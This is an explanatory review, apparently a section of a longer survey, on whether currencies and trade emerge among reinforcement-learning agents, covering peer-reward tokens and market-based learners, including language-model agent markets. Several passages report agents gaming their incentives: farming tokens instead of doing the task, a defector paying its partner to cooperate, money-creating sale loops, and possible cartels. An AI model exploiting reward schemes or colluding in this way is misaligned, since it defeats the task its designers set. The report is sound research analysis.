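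Johanson and colleagues deliberately left out any third item that could serve as money, and they said their agents had not adopted a currency. They hoped that later agents in a world with more goods might, for example, sell apples for chocolate and buy bananas with the chocolate, which they wrote "would be a significant milestone for reinforcement learning agents".

### Exchange around a campfire

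Fruit Market agents never learned to trade by giving or dropping fruit, which suggested that agents needed the offers and automatic swaps. A year later, *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) showed that agents could trade without them if they had to spend long enough together.

The Trading Game has four agents, each with its own network. Fruits grow in the two left corners of a small grid and greens in the two right corners, with five units in each patch. At each step, every agent automatically eats 0.1 units of whatever it has. It gets a reward of 1 if it eats both foods and 0.1 if it eats only one. It gets a further reward for picking newly grown food, but none for picking up food that an agent dropped. Agents can pick up all the food on their square or put down half a unit, and no rule connects one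 agent's drop to another's.

Days and nights last 24 steps each. In the dark, an agent loses up to 10 a step unless it stays near a campfire in the center. A day is long enough to empty one patch but not to collect both foods, so agents typically arrive at the fire with one kind of food and have nothing to do until morning.

The agents learned to gather food by day and return to the fire by night within about 10,000 rounds of training, then went another 45,000 without exchanging anything. Exchange began with half a unit over three nights and took thousands more rounds to level off. In four of five trials, the agents ended up in two fixed pairs, each swapping about 1.5 units of fruit for 1.5 units of greens a night. That is close to the practical limit, since the agents eat some of their food on the way back.

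The partners always traded the same way. They stood on neighboring squares, each put down half a unit, and then they changed places and picked up what the other had left. Meeting on one square would have been simpler, but the distance gives an agent time to take its food back if the other tries to cheat. To check this explanation, Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent in each pair. They tried taking back its food after the partner had put some down, and grabbing the partner's food without leaving any. In all four trials, every partner protected its food or took it back.

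This is direct evidence of exchange because it shows that each agent's giving depended on the other's, which a record of trades can't show. The agents' caution is a little surprising. Losing half a unit reduces an agent's reward by only about 0.5, and does so some time later, while a completed swap increases it by about 4.5, so one might expect agents to risk being cheated fairly often.

The agents were worse at defending themselves against outsiders. Garbus and Pollack steered an agent from one pair toward the other pair and stole food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the thief. Others refused to trade while it was next to them, or stopped trading after the first theft.

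In the fifth trial, two agents shared one fruit patch, a third collected all the greens from another patch, and the fourth gathered both foods for itself. The agent with the greens learned to drop some for one of the fruit gatherers, then trade with the other while the first was collecting them. When the researchers stopped it from leaving the greens, the gatherer that usually took them stood in the way of the trade and tried to grab the fruit. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, an anthropological term for letting others take food that isn't worth defending.

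The agents often didn't trade with new partners. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, some of the new pairs traded almost as much as the old ones, but many traded nothing, even though all four agents had spent half their training within a few squares of one another. This is a serious limitation, because a currency has to work between agents who don't usually deal with each other.

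The terms of trade also failed to follow scarcity. When one food was 1.5 times as plentiful as the other, agents at first gave the plentiful one away because they had more than they could eat, but they eventually traded the two roughly one for one. Garbus and Pollack had expected a ratio closer to three for two, and they do not explain the result. In the Fruit Market, agents may have learned to respond to scarcity partly because the matching rule rewarded them for outbidding one another, since a seller who offered more than its neighbors was matched before them. When Johanson and colleagues removed that preference by requiring exactly opposite offers, the ratios became unpredictable.

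The campfire seems to have been essential. When the maximum darkness penalty was cut from 10 to 3, agents stayed out later to gather both foods, traded less and earned less in total. They even lost more to darkness than agents facing the full penalty. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they would never eat but seldom got any in return, and ten days of training did not change this. Garbus and Pollack think the fire worked because it repeatedly brought the same agents together, which gave a partner time to respond to a gift or a refusal.

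Repeated meetings helped agents discover exchange, but in theory agents who keep meeting can also sustain cooperation without money. Agents in a large market of strangers would have more use for a currency but a much smaller chance of learning to trade.

### Gold, coins and balances

The 2022 and 2023 experiments show what the learning methods of the time could do. The obvious next step was to add a durable token that gives no reward and that agents can refuse. Several related studies include money, but the designer supplied it in each one.

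Neural MMO, a research environment modeled on online role-playing games, has the richest market. Garbus and Pollack describe its exchange system, which Suarez and Isola added in 2022. Agents in different professions make items that other professions need to advance. They list items for sale at a price in gold, and any agent can buy them from any location. There are 161 kinds of item.

With so many goods and so much specialization, barter would be very hard here, unlike in the Fruit Market. But sellers here can accept only gold, so agents don't have to find out which object others will take. They still have to learn from delayed reward that selling is worthwhile because gold buys useful items. Gold also passes the price test automatically, since the rules require every seller to name a price in it. To test whether a currency emerges, a designer could let sellers ask for any of the 161 items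 and see whether they converged on one.

*The AI Economist*, a 2020 simulation for designing taxes, has similar coins, and later researchers have kept them. In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), which uses the same simulated world, agents bid coins for wood and stone. Johanson and colleagues note that agents in the original simulation get a reward for the coins they carry, so they would want coins even if nobody else accepted them.

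Deep learning has also entered the mathematical models that economists use to study inflation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2021), a neural network plays a single household that represents the whole population. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the household's reward in each period as

$$u(c_t) + v(m_t) - w(n_t)$$

where $c_t$ is what it consumes, $m_t$ is how much its money can buy and $n_t$ is how much it works. The network learned stable behavior under combinations of tax and interest-rate policy where an older model of learning fails. But the term $v(m_t)$ rewards the household for having money, much like a bonus for every shell, and there are no other agents who could refuse it. The model can help explain how people respond to monetary policy once money has value. It can't explain why they accept money.

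*History Matters* (2026) comes closer, because its two agents hand money to each other. They learn separately by Q-learning, the method Flynn used, and take turns choosing whether to give up a little reward so that the other gets a large benefit. Without money, neither agent ever helped the other, but the agents reached full cooperation when the designers added balances they could transfer.

Flynn's two agents had failed to learn to trade food for tokens, but this result suggests that payments can sometimes support cooperation in a population of two, though the tasks differ in many other ways. However, the designers supplied both the money and the means of transferring it. With only two agents, money that one pays out can come back only from the other. The balances could therefore be just a running record of who owes whom a favor, and the experiment has no third agent that could show otherwise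 by accepting the money from an agent it had never dealt with.

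## What happens when the designer supplies the tokens?

Researchers who want self-interested agents to cooperate sometimes use peer incentivization, in which agents reward one another directly with tokens that count as reward for whoever receives them. Unlike the payments in the classifier systems of 1990, which passed between rules inside one learner, these tokens pass between agents. The agents don't have to discover that a token is worth having, but they may still have to learn when to send one. The outcome depends heavily on whose reward is reduced when a token is sent and on whether all the agents' tokens have the same value.

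### Paying for cooperation

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that most of these researchers use, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Whatever its partner does, an agent gains 1 by defecting, so two self-interested learners usually both defect and get −2 each.

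Now suppose each agent sends the other a token worth 1.5 whenever the other cooperates. One agent's reward is then:

| | No tokens | Tokens, sender pays nothing | Tokens, sender pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperates, partner defects | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| It defects, partner cooperates | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With either kind of token, cooperating now earns an agent 0.5 more than defecting, whatever its partner does. Any token worth more than 1 would make cooperating the better choice. If sending a token takes nothing from the sender, two cooperators together receive 1. The most a pair can earn from the game alone is −2, so the tokens have added 3 to their total reward. If the token's value is deducted from the sender's reward, tokens only move reward from one agent to the other.

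The last column holds only if senders keep their promise, and an agent does better to keep the 1.5 once its partner has cooperated. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for games that agents play once. If the gift comes out of the sender's own reward, sending it is always worse for the sender than making the same move without it, so no gifts remain in equilibrium and the equilibria are those of the original game. An agent that could bind itself to send the gift would gain, because it would give up 1.5 for cooperation worth 2 to it. Without a binding promise, it needs some later benefit to make sending the gift worthwhile.

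Gifts can still matter while agents are learning. Wang and colleagues studied the Stag Hunt, in which an agent that forages always gets 1, two agents that hunt together get 2 each, and an agent that hunts alone loses 6 in the medium-risk version. Hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts at least seven times in eight, so agents that begin by choosing at random often learn to forage. When agents could give away some of their own reward, more pairs learned to hunt together. Early gifts made hunting less risky, and once both agents hunted, they had no reason to keep giving. Agents should instead use a currency more as they learn.

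### Gifts that the sender pays for

The idea of giving as an ordinary action comes from Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their ten agents gather apples that grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. If the agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there again until the next episode. Agents can also tag one another, which removes the target for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup added a beam that splits a gift worth 1 among all the agents it reaches, and tried three rules for who pays:

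- *Zero-sum.* The sender loses 1 for every gift, on the principle that "what I give is what I lose".
- *Fixed budget.* Each agent can give away 40 an episode at no cost to its own reward.
- *Replenishable budget.* An agent's budget grows by 1 for every two apples it collects, and giving again costs it no reward.

Without gifts, the agents overharvested between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500 and then recovered. They followed the same pattern with either kind of budget. With zero-sum gifts, they recovered almost immediately and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

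Zero-sum gifts clearly changed the course of learning, but the results don't show that agents used them to pay one another to leave apples on the trees. Other measurements suggest that the zero-sum agents recovered the same way as agents without gifts, by tagging each other until few enough remained active for the apples to grow back. They did so earlier, but all the populations ended up with about the same number of active agents. The agents also couldn't tell one another apart, so none could reward a particular neighbor for past restraint.

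### Learning what to pay for

Giving is difficult to learn because its benefit comes late. A gift changes the receiver's behavior only after the receiver has updated its policy, often several episodes later, while the giver's algorithm normally adds up reward within one episode. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, dealt with this by giving each agent a second neural network, called an incentive function. It observes what the other agents do and sets a reward for each of them. Training has three steps:

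1. The agents play an episode, and the receivers update their policies using the game's rewards and the incentives together.
2. They play another episode with the new policies.
3. Each giver works out how its incentives changed the others' policies and how those changes affected its own reward from the game. It then adjusts its incentive function to increase that reward, less a cost for giving.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a receiver becomes more likely to cooperate if

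$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1 > 0$$

where $\eta_C$ and $\eta_D$ are the incentives it gets for cooperating and defecting. This is the same threshold of 1 as in the table. Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents end up cooperating, because each gains 2 when the other cooperates and so keeps raising $\eta_C$ and lowering $\eta_D$.

Their method, LIO, also solved a game in which one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that another can leave through a door and collect 10. Pairs came close to the best possible total of 9. Agents with ordinary giving actions instead of an incentive function solved it only in some runs. In a harder game, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, one agent learned to clean and the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

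However, the penalty for giving rewards was often small or absent. It applies to the incentive function during training, and the giver's policy never loses any reward. A penalty weight that was too high drove incentives to zero before the agents had learned what incentives could do. Yang and colleagues set the weight to 1 in the lever game, 0.0001 in the river game and zero in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof of cooperation therefore covers agents that can reward each other without losing any reward themselves.

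Free incentives also allow exploitation. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and rewarded its partner for cooperating. The partner could not refuse the incentive. The pair's total from the game was about −3, worse than the −2 of mutual cooperation.

### A token with a reply

Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange, or MATE, lets receivers answer. Its developers first presented it in 2022, and Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, extended the tests. After every move, the agents go through two rounds of messages:

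1. *Request.* An agent checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected. If so, it sends a token worth $x$ to each of its neighbors, as a kind of thanks.
2. *Response.* Each neighbor adds $x$ to its own reward and makes the same check. It answers with $+x$ if the result is satisfactory and $-x$ if it is not.

The check uses the agent's learned estimate $V$ of its future reward. An agent is satisfied if

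$$r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t \ge 0$$

where $r_t$ is the reward it has just received. It then learns from $r_t$ plus the largest request it received plus the smallest response. Because the smallest response counts, one dissatisfied neighbor is enough to penalize an agent, however many others are content.

In the prisoner's dilemma with $x = 1$, two satisfied cooperators get −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 each. If one agent exploits the other, it is satisfied and sends a token. The victim gets −3 + 1 = −2, which is still worse than it expected, so it responds with −1, leaving the defector with −1. Against a cooperator, switching from cooperation to defection used to gain an agent 1 and now loses it 2. The victim's rejection would be unusual in trade, because the victim keeps the token it rejects and the sender loses 1.

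Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, worked out how large the token must be. With $T$ for the reward for exploiting a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for being exploited, cooperation requires

$$x \ge \max\left\{P - S,\; \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}$$

Here the token must be at least 1, which is MATE's default. This calculation assumes that two defectors send each other no tokens, but the check doesn't guarantee that. It compares an agent's situation with its expectations, so agents used to getting −2 may find it satisfactory and send tokens anyway.

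### How well MATE works

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times in three settings. They measured efficiency by rewards from the environment alone, so tokens could not inflate the scores.

| | The dilemma | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 150 rounds | Defecting always pays | MATE and LIO learned to cooperate; gifting and agents without incentives learned to defect |
| Coins, 2 or 4 agents | Any coin brings 1, but taking another agent's color costs that agent 2 | MATE was the most efficient and took the highest share of own-color coins |
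| Apple harvest, 6 or 12 agents | Overharvesting stops regrowth | Little difference with 6 agents; with 12, MATE was the most efficient and its efficiency did not decline |

These results depend on the check. When agents compared their latest reward with their past average, without estimating the future, they defected in the prisoner's dilemma and did worse than every other learning method in the harvest with 12 agents.

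Phan and colleagues then made one agent break the protocol by leaving the exchange completely, not sending requests, or ignoring responses. In the harvest, where agents communicate only with those they can see, this made no difference. In the four-agent coin game, all three deviations reduced efficiency. Leaving completely did the most harm, though the group still did better than agents without incentives. The researchers chose these deviations in advance, so an agent that learned to cheat might find a more damaging one, such as answering $-x$ every time, which would penalize others without reducing its own reward.

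The pattern was similar when messages were lost. In the coin game, performance fell once messages failed 10% of the time. In the harvest, it held up at failure rates of up to 40% and dropped sharply at 80%.

The token's value mattered more. Phan and colleagues tried values of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. In the four-agent coin game, every value except 1 made the group less efficient than agents moving at random. With higher values, one agent often "bribed" the others to stay away and collected the coins alone. In the harvest, values from 0.5 to 2 worked well. At 4, agents within sight of one another could earn more by exchanging tokens than by picking apples, so most had little reason to pick any.

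Agents give up none of their own reward when they send these tokens. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that MATE therefore increases the total reward in the system and changes the game. With $N$ agents, it can add as much as $2Nx$ at each step. This complicates the comparison with zero-sum gifting, where any reward an agent sends is deducted from its own.

### Agreeing on a number

If the right token value depends on the game, agents might find it for themselves. *MEDIATE* is the closest attempt at this. It first tested two agents using MATE with different token values. In the coin game, pairs cooperated most when both agents used a value of 1 or both used 2, and less when one used 1 and the other used 2. The agent with the larger token had more influence over what the other learned. Agents therefore seem to need a token value that suits the game and is the same for both of them.

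Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and revises it after every ten episodes:

$$x_i \leftarrow \max\left(x_i + 0.1\,\frac{\bar V_{\text{new}} - \bar V_{\text{old}}}{\bar V_{\text{old}}}\,|r_{\min}|,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\bar V$ is the agent's typical estimate of future reward during those episodes, and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward it has ever received. If its estimate rises from 4 to 5 and its lowest reward was −2, the token grows by 0.1 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.05.

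The agents then average their values without revealing them. Suppose three agents have tokens of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. Each splits its value into three random shares that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The first might split 0.6 into 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4. Each agent then adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The sums might be 1.7, 0.2 and 1.1, which add up to 3. Dividing by three gives everybody a common token of 1, and nobody has learned anyone else's value. In one version, each agent revises this average next. In the other, it keeps revising its own private value and uses the average only for the exchange.

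The word "agreement" may be misleading here, because no agent proposes a number, considers anyone else's or decides whether to accept the result. The designer specified what a token does, when agents send it, how they revise it and that they must average their tokens. The agents contribute only their learned estimates of future reward. The tokens settled within the first 1,000 rounds of training, which is unsurprising because each revision depends on how much those estimates are still changing. The averaging also relies on honest reports. If the third agent reported 100 instead of 1.5, the common token would be almost 34.

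The experiments allow one useful comparison, because some agents revised their own tokens without averaging them. For the coin games, the table shows the share of coins that agents took in their own color. Rewards in the two-agent game were a tenth of the usual size.

| | Coins, 2 agents | Coins, 6 agents | Harvest, total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged token, next revision from the average | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1,212 |
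| Averaged token, next revision from own value | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1,232 |
| Own token, no averaging | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1,204 |
| MATE with a fixed token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1,192 |
| Gifts from a budget | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1,232 |
| Zero-sum gifts | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,230 |
| No incentives | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,220 |

If six agents took coins without regard to color, about 0.17 of the coins each agent took would be its own color. Agents that chose their own tokens hardly did better than that, while averaging the tokens raised the share to between 0.4 and 0.5. This is fairly good evidence that a common number helped. A fixed token of 1 did nearly as well as the averaged tokens, so the source of the number mattered less. With two agents and smaller rewards, the fixed token was too large, and choosing a suitable value helped more.

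The harvest results don't support any of this. The scores are nearly tied, and agents with no incentives did better than one of the two averaging methods. *MEDIATE* correctly counts its method among the best performers there, but using no incentives works about as well. The paper also notes that nobody has yet tested the method with agents that try to undermine it.

### Doing without the token

By 2026 some of the same researchers had dropped the common token. Altmann and colleagues began with the problem that rewards can change during training. If every reward in the prisoner's dilemma triples, the dilemma is the same, but MATE needs a token of at least 3. If the token is still 1, an agent facing a defector gets −8 by cooperating and −6 by defecting.

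In their method, DRIVE, a satisfied agent sends its neighbors its latest reward. Each neighbor replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reward it was sent, and the two agents adjust their rewards by that difference. Suppose a defector getting 0 keeps exploiting an agent that gets −3. The victim replies with −3, and the adjustment swaps their rewards, leaving the defector with −3 and the victim with 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, and multiplying all the rewards by three doesn't change this.

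Altmann and colleagues tested four patterns of changing rewards in the same kinds of games. DRIVE kept agents cooperating, apart from brief dips when one pattern took the rewards close to zero. MATE got worse in every case but one. However, DRIVE depends on truthful messages, and Altmann and colleagues concede that false replies could penalize agents that had done nothing wrong. It also needs every agent's rewards to be on the same scale, because agents subtract one agent's reward from another's. In the tests, the reward changes always affected all agents equally.

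Other papers keep the simpler schemes or use peer rewards for new purposes. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) still includes zero-sum and budget gifting, with a separate decision about whether to give. In *PIMAEX* (2025), agents reward their peers for influencing them to discover unfamiliar situations, which is meant to improve exploration.

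### Is any of this money?

Arguably, none of these tokens is money, because each one is a reward in itself. In gifting and LIO an agent can't refuse a token, and in MATE it keeps the token even when it refuses, so we would learn nothing from an acceptance rate. Agents also can't save a token and spend it later. Early in training, Lupu and Precup's zero-sum agents gave away more than they had collected in apples, which would be impossible with a limited supply of shells.

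One could argue that these experiments show how a shared number can help agents cooperate once they have one, and were never meant to explain acceptance. The six-agent coin game supports this. But the number in that game sets how strongly one agent's satisfaction affects another agent's learning. It isn't a price or a record of what anyone owes, so it isn't a unit of account either.

Doubling MATE's token from 1 to 2 ruined cooperation among four agents collecting coins because the token's value in reward was fixed and nothing else could adjust. Sellers who are paid in shells, by contrast, can raise their prices when shells become more plentiful. The sensitivity to token size is therefore a problem for designers who supply tokens, but it gives little reason to expect the same trouble from an emergent currency with flexible prices.

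Lupu and Precup's replenishable budget could be turned into a test of emergent money by changing one rule, so that a gift adds to the receiver's budget instead of its reward. Agents would then have a reason to want gifts only if they could use them to get something from other agents. Lupu and Precup kept gifts from refilling budgets to avoid feedback loops, but an experimenter studying money would be looking for a feedback loop in which each agent accepts tokens because others do.

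## Can a currency inside a learning system be kept tied to its task?

When MATE's token was worth 4, agents in the apple harvest could earn more by exchanging tokens than by picking apples, because each token added reward without taking any from another agent. A designer can prevent this by controlling where money comes from. Since the 1980s, researchers have built learners as small economies in which agents buy and sell the right to act. If new money enters such an economy only as reward from the environment, the agents can't get richer as a group without earning that reward.

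This money is a supplied currency. The program debits the buyer and credits the seller, so no agent has to discover that others will accept payment. But the money resembles ordinary money more than MATE's tokens do, because a buyer has less after paying and each stage of the task has a price.

### The accounts of a task

Suppose a task takes three steps, and agents A, B and C can each do one of them. Before each step, agents bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, takes its step, and sells the right to the next agent. A acts first and has no previous owner to pay, so its payment goes to the system and leaves circulation.

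| | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 from B | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 from C | 3 |
| C | 8 | 10 as reward for the finished task | 2 |

The profits add up to 8, which is the reward minus A's first payment. The other payments cancel, because what one agent pays another receives. The same holds for a chain of any length. If agent $t$ pays $p_t$ and gets $r_t$ from the environment, then

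$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\,(r_t + p_{t+1} - p_t) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t \;-\; p_1$$

where $p_{n+1}$ is zero because nobody buys the finished task.

A and B receive no reward from the environment, but they profit because C will pay for a half-finished task that it can complete. These payments pass credit for the reward back to the early steps, as in the bucket brigade.

The rule limits what the group can gain, but it doesn't stop one agent from profiting at another's expense. If C fails at the last step, A and B still make 3 each while C loses 8. With savings of 40, C could do this five times before running out of money, and A and B would make 15 each from failed tasks. The tie between money and task therefore depends on agents running out of money, which may take a while.

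Now suppose that each sale also creates one unit, which goes to the seller. B buys the right to act from A for 5, and A gets 6. A buys it back for 5, and B gets 6. Each is now 1 ahead. After a hundred such sales, they have gained a hundred units between them without doing any work. They would have had to complete the task 17 times to earn as much by honest trade. If the system keeps and copies its richest agents, it will fill with copies of A and B.

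### Baum's two rules

John Holland's original bucket brigade did not make the system conserve money, so agents could generate money from nothing and cause inflation, as *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) explains. Jürgen Schmidhuber added conservation in 1987. He also let agents set their own bids, according to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025), which gives a history of the field. But in one of his systems, agents could still steal from each other.

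Theft does not violate conservation. If another agent, D, takes A's profit of 3, the total is still 8. But D now has money for doing nothing, and A may go broke even though it did its job. According to Kwee and colleagues, Holland's scheme also had loopholes that could let an agent profit from actions that didn't help the system as a whole.

In the 1990s Eric Baum combined two rules, conservation of money and property rights, in a system he called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. One agent at a time owns the right to act. The owner collects any reward that arrives during its turn, and it alone receives the next owner's payment. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum argued that prices in such a market come to estimate the future reward from using each agent, so the highest bidder is also the agent with the highest estimated reward. A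 new agent can enter only if it expects to do better than its direct competitors.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, started with programs made of random code. One of their tests was Blocks World, where agents have to copy a stack of colored blocks by moving one block at a time. They reported that their economy solved almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most 8 blocks. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

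### A difficult replication

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of the machine and had much less success. Their economy typically learned to copy stacks of 5 blocks and then stopped improving. When they installed five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a general solution, the same program built stacks of 30 within 1,000 tasks, so the economy could run a good set of agents even though it couldn't find one. It also progressed much more slowly once new agents could enter, probably because newcomers always outbid the incumbents and disrupted a working chain. Kwee and colleagues wrote that making the machine stable "still seems to remain an art".

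The rebuild gave each agent one rule instead of several and always paid a reward of 100, while Baum and Durdanovic had paid more for larger tasks. Agents also paid a small tax on computing time, so the fixed reward may have made tall stacks less profitable. Still, two sound accounting rules weren't enough to make the economy learn.

The economy did better in a small maze. Two positions in the maze look identical to the agents, but the food is east of one and west of the other. Kwee and colleagues added a single bit of memory that agents could set to 0 or 1. After about 1,000 tasks, the economy had learned to record which side it had started from. An agent that only sets the bit never reaches the food, so it has to earn money by selling to the next agent.

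At one point the economy had over 1,000 agents, but only eight survived, and all of them bid 100. Each paid 100 and received 100, either from the next owner or as the reward, so the group's profit was zero, apart from the tax. Conservation doesn't make agents efficient, however. One learned route set the memory bit to 1 and then back to 0 before it mattered. The extra steps cost the agents almost nothing because each got its money back at the next sale.

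### An auction that rewards honest bids

Baum argued that agents should bid the future reward they expect from acting, but the rules don't give them a clear reason to, because an agent that pays its own bid profits more if it can win with a lower one. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An agent's bid then determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it does best to bid what the right to act is worth to it.

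The difficulty is what to pay the seller. Suppose C bids 8 for B's half-finished task and the next-highest bid is 6. Chang and colleagues compared three payment rules:

| Payment rule | C pays | B receives | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bucket brigade | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Under the Vickrey rule, B learns the full value of its work, but each sale creates money. If money is conserved at the second-highest price, B learns too low a value. Under the bucket brigade, C has a reason to bid less than 8.

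The solution was to give each agent a clone that can take the same step. The clones value the task equally, so in theory the two highest bids are the same and all three rules give the same result. Chang and colleagues proved that it is then a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid the total reward that would follow if it acted now and the best agents acted afterward. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior. Since the highest bidder acts, these bids also lead the group to the best policy.

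The proof shows that this equilibrium exists, but learners may end up in a different one. Chang and colleagues give an example with two agents, one that values the right to act at 1 and another that values it at 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing, even though it is the worse agent. The second would have to pay 100 to outbid it, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Clones make this outcome less likely, because an agent that bids very high may have to pay close to its bid.

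### A bubble in practice

In one experiment, called Chain, the agents can move a marker left or right along a row of six positions. They earn a reward of 0.8 if the marker reaches the right-hand end within 20 steps, so the marker should always move right.

With the Vickrey rule, which doesn't conserve money, agents bid close to the true values, but the agent that moves left outbid the one that moves right. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, which can leave the marker going back and forth without reaching the goal. This back-and-forth is the loop between A and B in a real learning system. If the two highest bids were 0.7 and 0.6 at every step, each sale would create 0.1 in new money, and eight sales would create as much as the reward.

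Clones didn't prevent the bubble under this rule. Each agent samples its bid from a learned distribution, so even identical clones bid differently, and the highest bid is usually above the second-highest. The running system did not achieve the conservation that the proof assumes, so the designer had to build it into the payment rule.

Conservation alone didn't work either. Without clones, agents under both money-conserving rules learned to bid almost nothing, so hardly any of the reward reached the early steps. With clones, payments flowed back along the chain under both rules, and agents using the credit-conserving Vickrey rule learned fastest and came closest to the true values. The same rule worked on a harder task, in which agents rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits so that a fixed program could recognize them. They earned an average of 0.933 out of 1.

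In these experiments, a seller also receives 1% less than the price because of discounting. This loss penalizes delay, which nothing in the maze did, but it is too small to offset the money created by a large gap between the two highest bids.

### Agents with owners

A cloned agent makes no profit. If C has an exact copy, both will bid up to 10 for a position that leads to a reward of 10, and the winner gains nothing. This doesn't matter inside a single learner, whose agents can't leave, but *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that it matters a great deal if the agents belong to different companies. Owners have no reason to enter a market where they expect to earn nothing, and they would be unlikely to pay to build a competitor to their own agent.

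Gemp and colleagues therefore tested agents that were similar but not identical. In a simulated translation task, agents passed a text from language to language, paid for each step they took, and earned a dollar when it reached the right language. With only one agent for each pair of languages, there was often a single buyer, which could get the text for almost nothing. Under the Vickrey rule, the system had to supply up to 88 cents of new money in one sale. Under the two conserving rules, earlier agents couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt, which left other agents without competitors, and the market collapsed.

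Competition solved the problem. Gemp and colleagues tried four bidding methods under the bucket-brigade rule. Two of the methods kept the market going when two agents with slightly different costs served each pair, and all four methods did when each pair had four agents. The agents learned to bid a little less than the right to act was worth to them, which left them a profit.

They then used the same rule with language models. In a task that required finding and combining information from several publishers, the market answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for a single agent using the same model. A single agent with a larger model reached 78.8% at about ten times the cost. With another bidding method, the market answered only 40.0% correctly. Its agents compared each profit with their past average, so when competition reduced profits, they treated even winning bids as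 mistakes and bid too low. The market's gain over the single agent with the same model may be partly due to training on the task and a central model that rated each agent's relevance, since the single agents apparently had neither.

### Money that enters through newcomers

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the Hayek machine to language models. The agents all use the same model, but each has its own prompt and a fixed bid. The program creates new agents by rewriting the prompts of rich ones, removes agents that go bankrupt, and charges the rest a regular rent. A newcomer bids slightly more than its competitors so that it wins its first auction and is tested, and it goes bankrupt if it has bid too much.

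Qi and colleagues also tried bids that the models chose themselves and bids proportional to wealth. Fixed bids worked best, a result they relate to Baum's finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles. Bubbles can form even when money is conserved. B might pay 50 for a task worth 10 because it expects C to pay 60. The group still can't gain more than the reward, but for a time prices are a bad guide to which agent should act.

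There is also a leak in these accounts. Every new agent starts with some money, and Qi and colleagues describe no matching charge on its parent. In Kwee and colleagues' version, parents paid this money out of their own savings. The total wealth of the agents therefore grows with

$$\text{rewards} + \text{newcomers' starting money} - \text{first payments} - \text{rent}$$

and only the first term depends on the task. A newcomer that starts with 20 units and wastes two purchases at 10 each has passed 20 units to earlier agents, though nobody has earned a reward. The program does undo the payments from the attempt in which an agent goes bankrupt, but the earlier ones stand. The leak is much smaller than the loop between A and B, because agents can't repeat it at will. A designer could close it by charging the parents.

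It is unclear how much the market helps. On a set of math problems, agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average across runs was 43.9%, and the same model working alone scores 51.9%. In a test on financial research, removing the auction reduced average accuracy from 52.5% to 48.0%, while removing the step that replaces failed agents with corrected ones reduced it to 26.0%. Most of the improvement in that test therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts.

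Qi and colleagues also consider agents that collude. Payments within a cartel cancel out, so its members can survive only if together they take in at least as much from outside as they pay out. If the accounts are sound, A and B gain nothing by selling to each other. But outside income includes money from other agents as well as reward, and a cartel with enough of it could persist or even become a monopoly. Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work.

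### What the rules can't guarantee

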